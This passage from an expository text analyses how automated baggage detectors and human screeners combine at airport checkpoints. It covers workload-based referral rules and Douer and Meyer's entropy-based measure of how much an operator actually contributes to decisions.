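If the software marks 90% of hidden objects and officers find 80% of those, the checkpoint finds 72%. Software that marked 95% would raise this to 76%, while searches that found 90% of the marked objects would instead raise it to 81%. An agency that measures only the software's performance can't tell which improvement to pay for.

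The TSA's specifications for checked-baggage explosives detectors also included no test of the people who took part in the second and third levels of screening. According to a technical report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California, a machine had to exceed a minimum detection rate for each category of explosive and a higher minimum on average, stay below a maximum false alarm rate, and handle at least 450 bags an hour.

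The estimates for laptop bombs above have this weakness too, since they assume that staff find every bomb in an alarmed bag. If staff found only 80% of them, the detector's alarms would lead them to 60% of all the bombs instead of 75%. An airport that automates the decision should therefore use test explosives to check the bag search as well as the screening at the monitor.

### Referring items according to workload

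If the detector produces a probability instead of a yes or no, an airport could let the machine decide the clear cases and refer the doubtful ones to a person. The number of referrals could then depend on how busy that person is.

To find the best rule, measure all costs in needless searches. Let p be the probability that a bag contains a target, C the cost of a miss, h and f the operator's hit rate and false alarm rate, and w the cost of taking up the operator's time with one image. The expected costs are

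clear automatically: p × C
search automatically: 1 − p
refer to the operator: p × (1 − h) × C + (1 − p) × f + w

The machine should choose whichever response to an alarm does the least harm on average. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless search, and the operator finds 80% of targets and sends 10% of harmless bags to be searched.

| Cost of the operator's time (w) | Clear automatically | Refer to the operator | Search automatically |
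|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (quiet) | Below 0.25% | 0.25–3.8% | Above 3.8% |
| 0.5 (busy) | Below 0.75% | 0.75–1.9% | Above 1.9% |
| 0.7 (very busy) | Below about 1% | Nothing | Above about 1% |

As the operator gets busier, the machine clears more bags and sends more to be searched without the operator's involvement. At 2% prevalence, a bag that sets off the 86%/20% detector has an 8% probability of containing a threat, which is high enough to justify an automatic search in every row of the table. The probability is 0.36% for a bag that doesn't set it off. In quiet periods, the rule would therefore have the operator look at bags without an alarm, as with an automated decision. In busy periods nobody would look at them, which amounts to full automation at a very busy checkpoint.

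The calculation keeps the cost of a search constant, but the search table is likely to be busiest when the monitor is busiest. A higher search cost at those times would move the upper limit back up. The rule also treats the operator's hit rate as fixed, but hurried people miss more threats, which is another reason to refer fewer images at busy times.

Its main weakness is that an attacker could choose the busiest hour, when a bag given a low threat probability is most likely to pass unviewed. The machine's probability estimates are also least reliable for threats unlike those its developers used. An airport could limit both problems by referring a random share of low-probability bags to an operator at all times, even when the formula would clear them.

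### How much does the operator contribute?

Giving a person the final decision does not guarantee that the person has much influence. Douer and Meyer's Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model measures that influence as the share of the uncertainty in the final decisions that remains after we know what the machine advised. The measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory:

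responsibility = entropy of the decisions, given the machine's advice / entropy of the decisions

The person's responsibility is 0 if they always follow the advice, because knowing the advice then removes all uncertainty about their decisions, and 1 if the advice gives no information about their decisions.

Suppose an aid has a d' of 3 and is right on 93% of items, while its operator has a d' of 1. Half of the items are targets, and both kinds of error are equally bad. An alarm multiplies the odds of a target by 14. By the criterion formula, the operator should dismiss the alarm only if their own evidence lies more than 2.6 standard deviations towards the harmless side of the midpoint, which almost never happens. The table shows the results for 1,000 items, along with those for two other operators who use the same aid.

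| Operator | Decisions that overrule the aid | Wrong decisions | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the aid decides alone) | 0 | 67 | 0% |
| d' of 1, uses the aid ideally | 2 | 67 | 2% |
| d' of 1, ignores the aid | 334 | 309 | 92% |
| d' of 3, uses the aid ideally | 57 | 26 | 32% |

The operator in the second row is allowed to overrule the aid on any item but does so in only about 2 of every 1,000 decisions, and those changes are wrong nearly as often as they are right. The aid alone makes 66.8 errors per 1,000 items, and the aid and operator together make 66.5. An employer who paid someone to review every item would gain one extra correct decision for about every 3,400 items.

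High responsibility doesn't guarantee good decisions. The operator in the third row controls nearly every outcome and makes more than four times as many errors. The fourth operator is as good as the aid and prevents more than half of its errors while overruling about 6% of its advice. In this model, Douer and Meyer's students with poor sensitivity and a strong aid took more responsibility than their ability justified, because they gave the aid's advice too little weight.

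If an airport lets screeners dismiss alarms but a sensible screener should almost never do so, it would be unfair to blame her for an error she made by following the machine. The managers who chose the detector and its threshold had much more influence on the result. The ResQu measure doesn't include their contribution, because it treats the detector and its threshold as fixed.

It also describes normal operation, and an operator who has little influence during normal operation may be a poor backup if the aid fails. Suppose the aid in the example breaks down and gives no alarm for any item. Until the operator notices, they will keep using the strict criterion that was right when a working aid gave no alarm, and will find fewer than 2% of the targets. The same person could find 69% without any aid.
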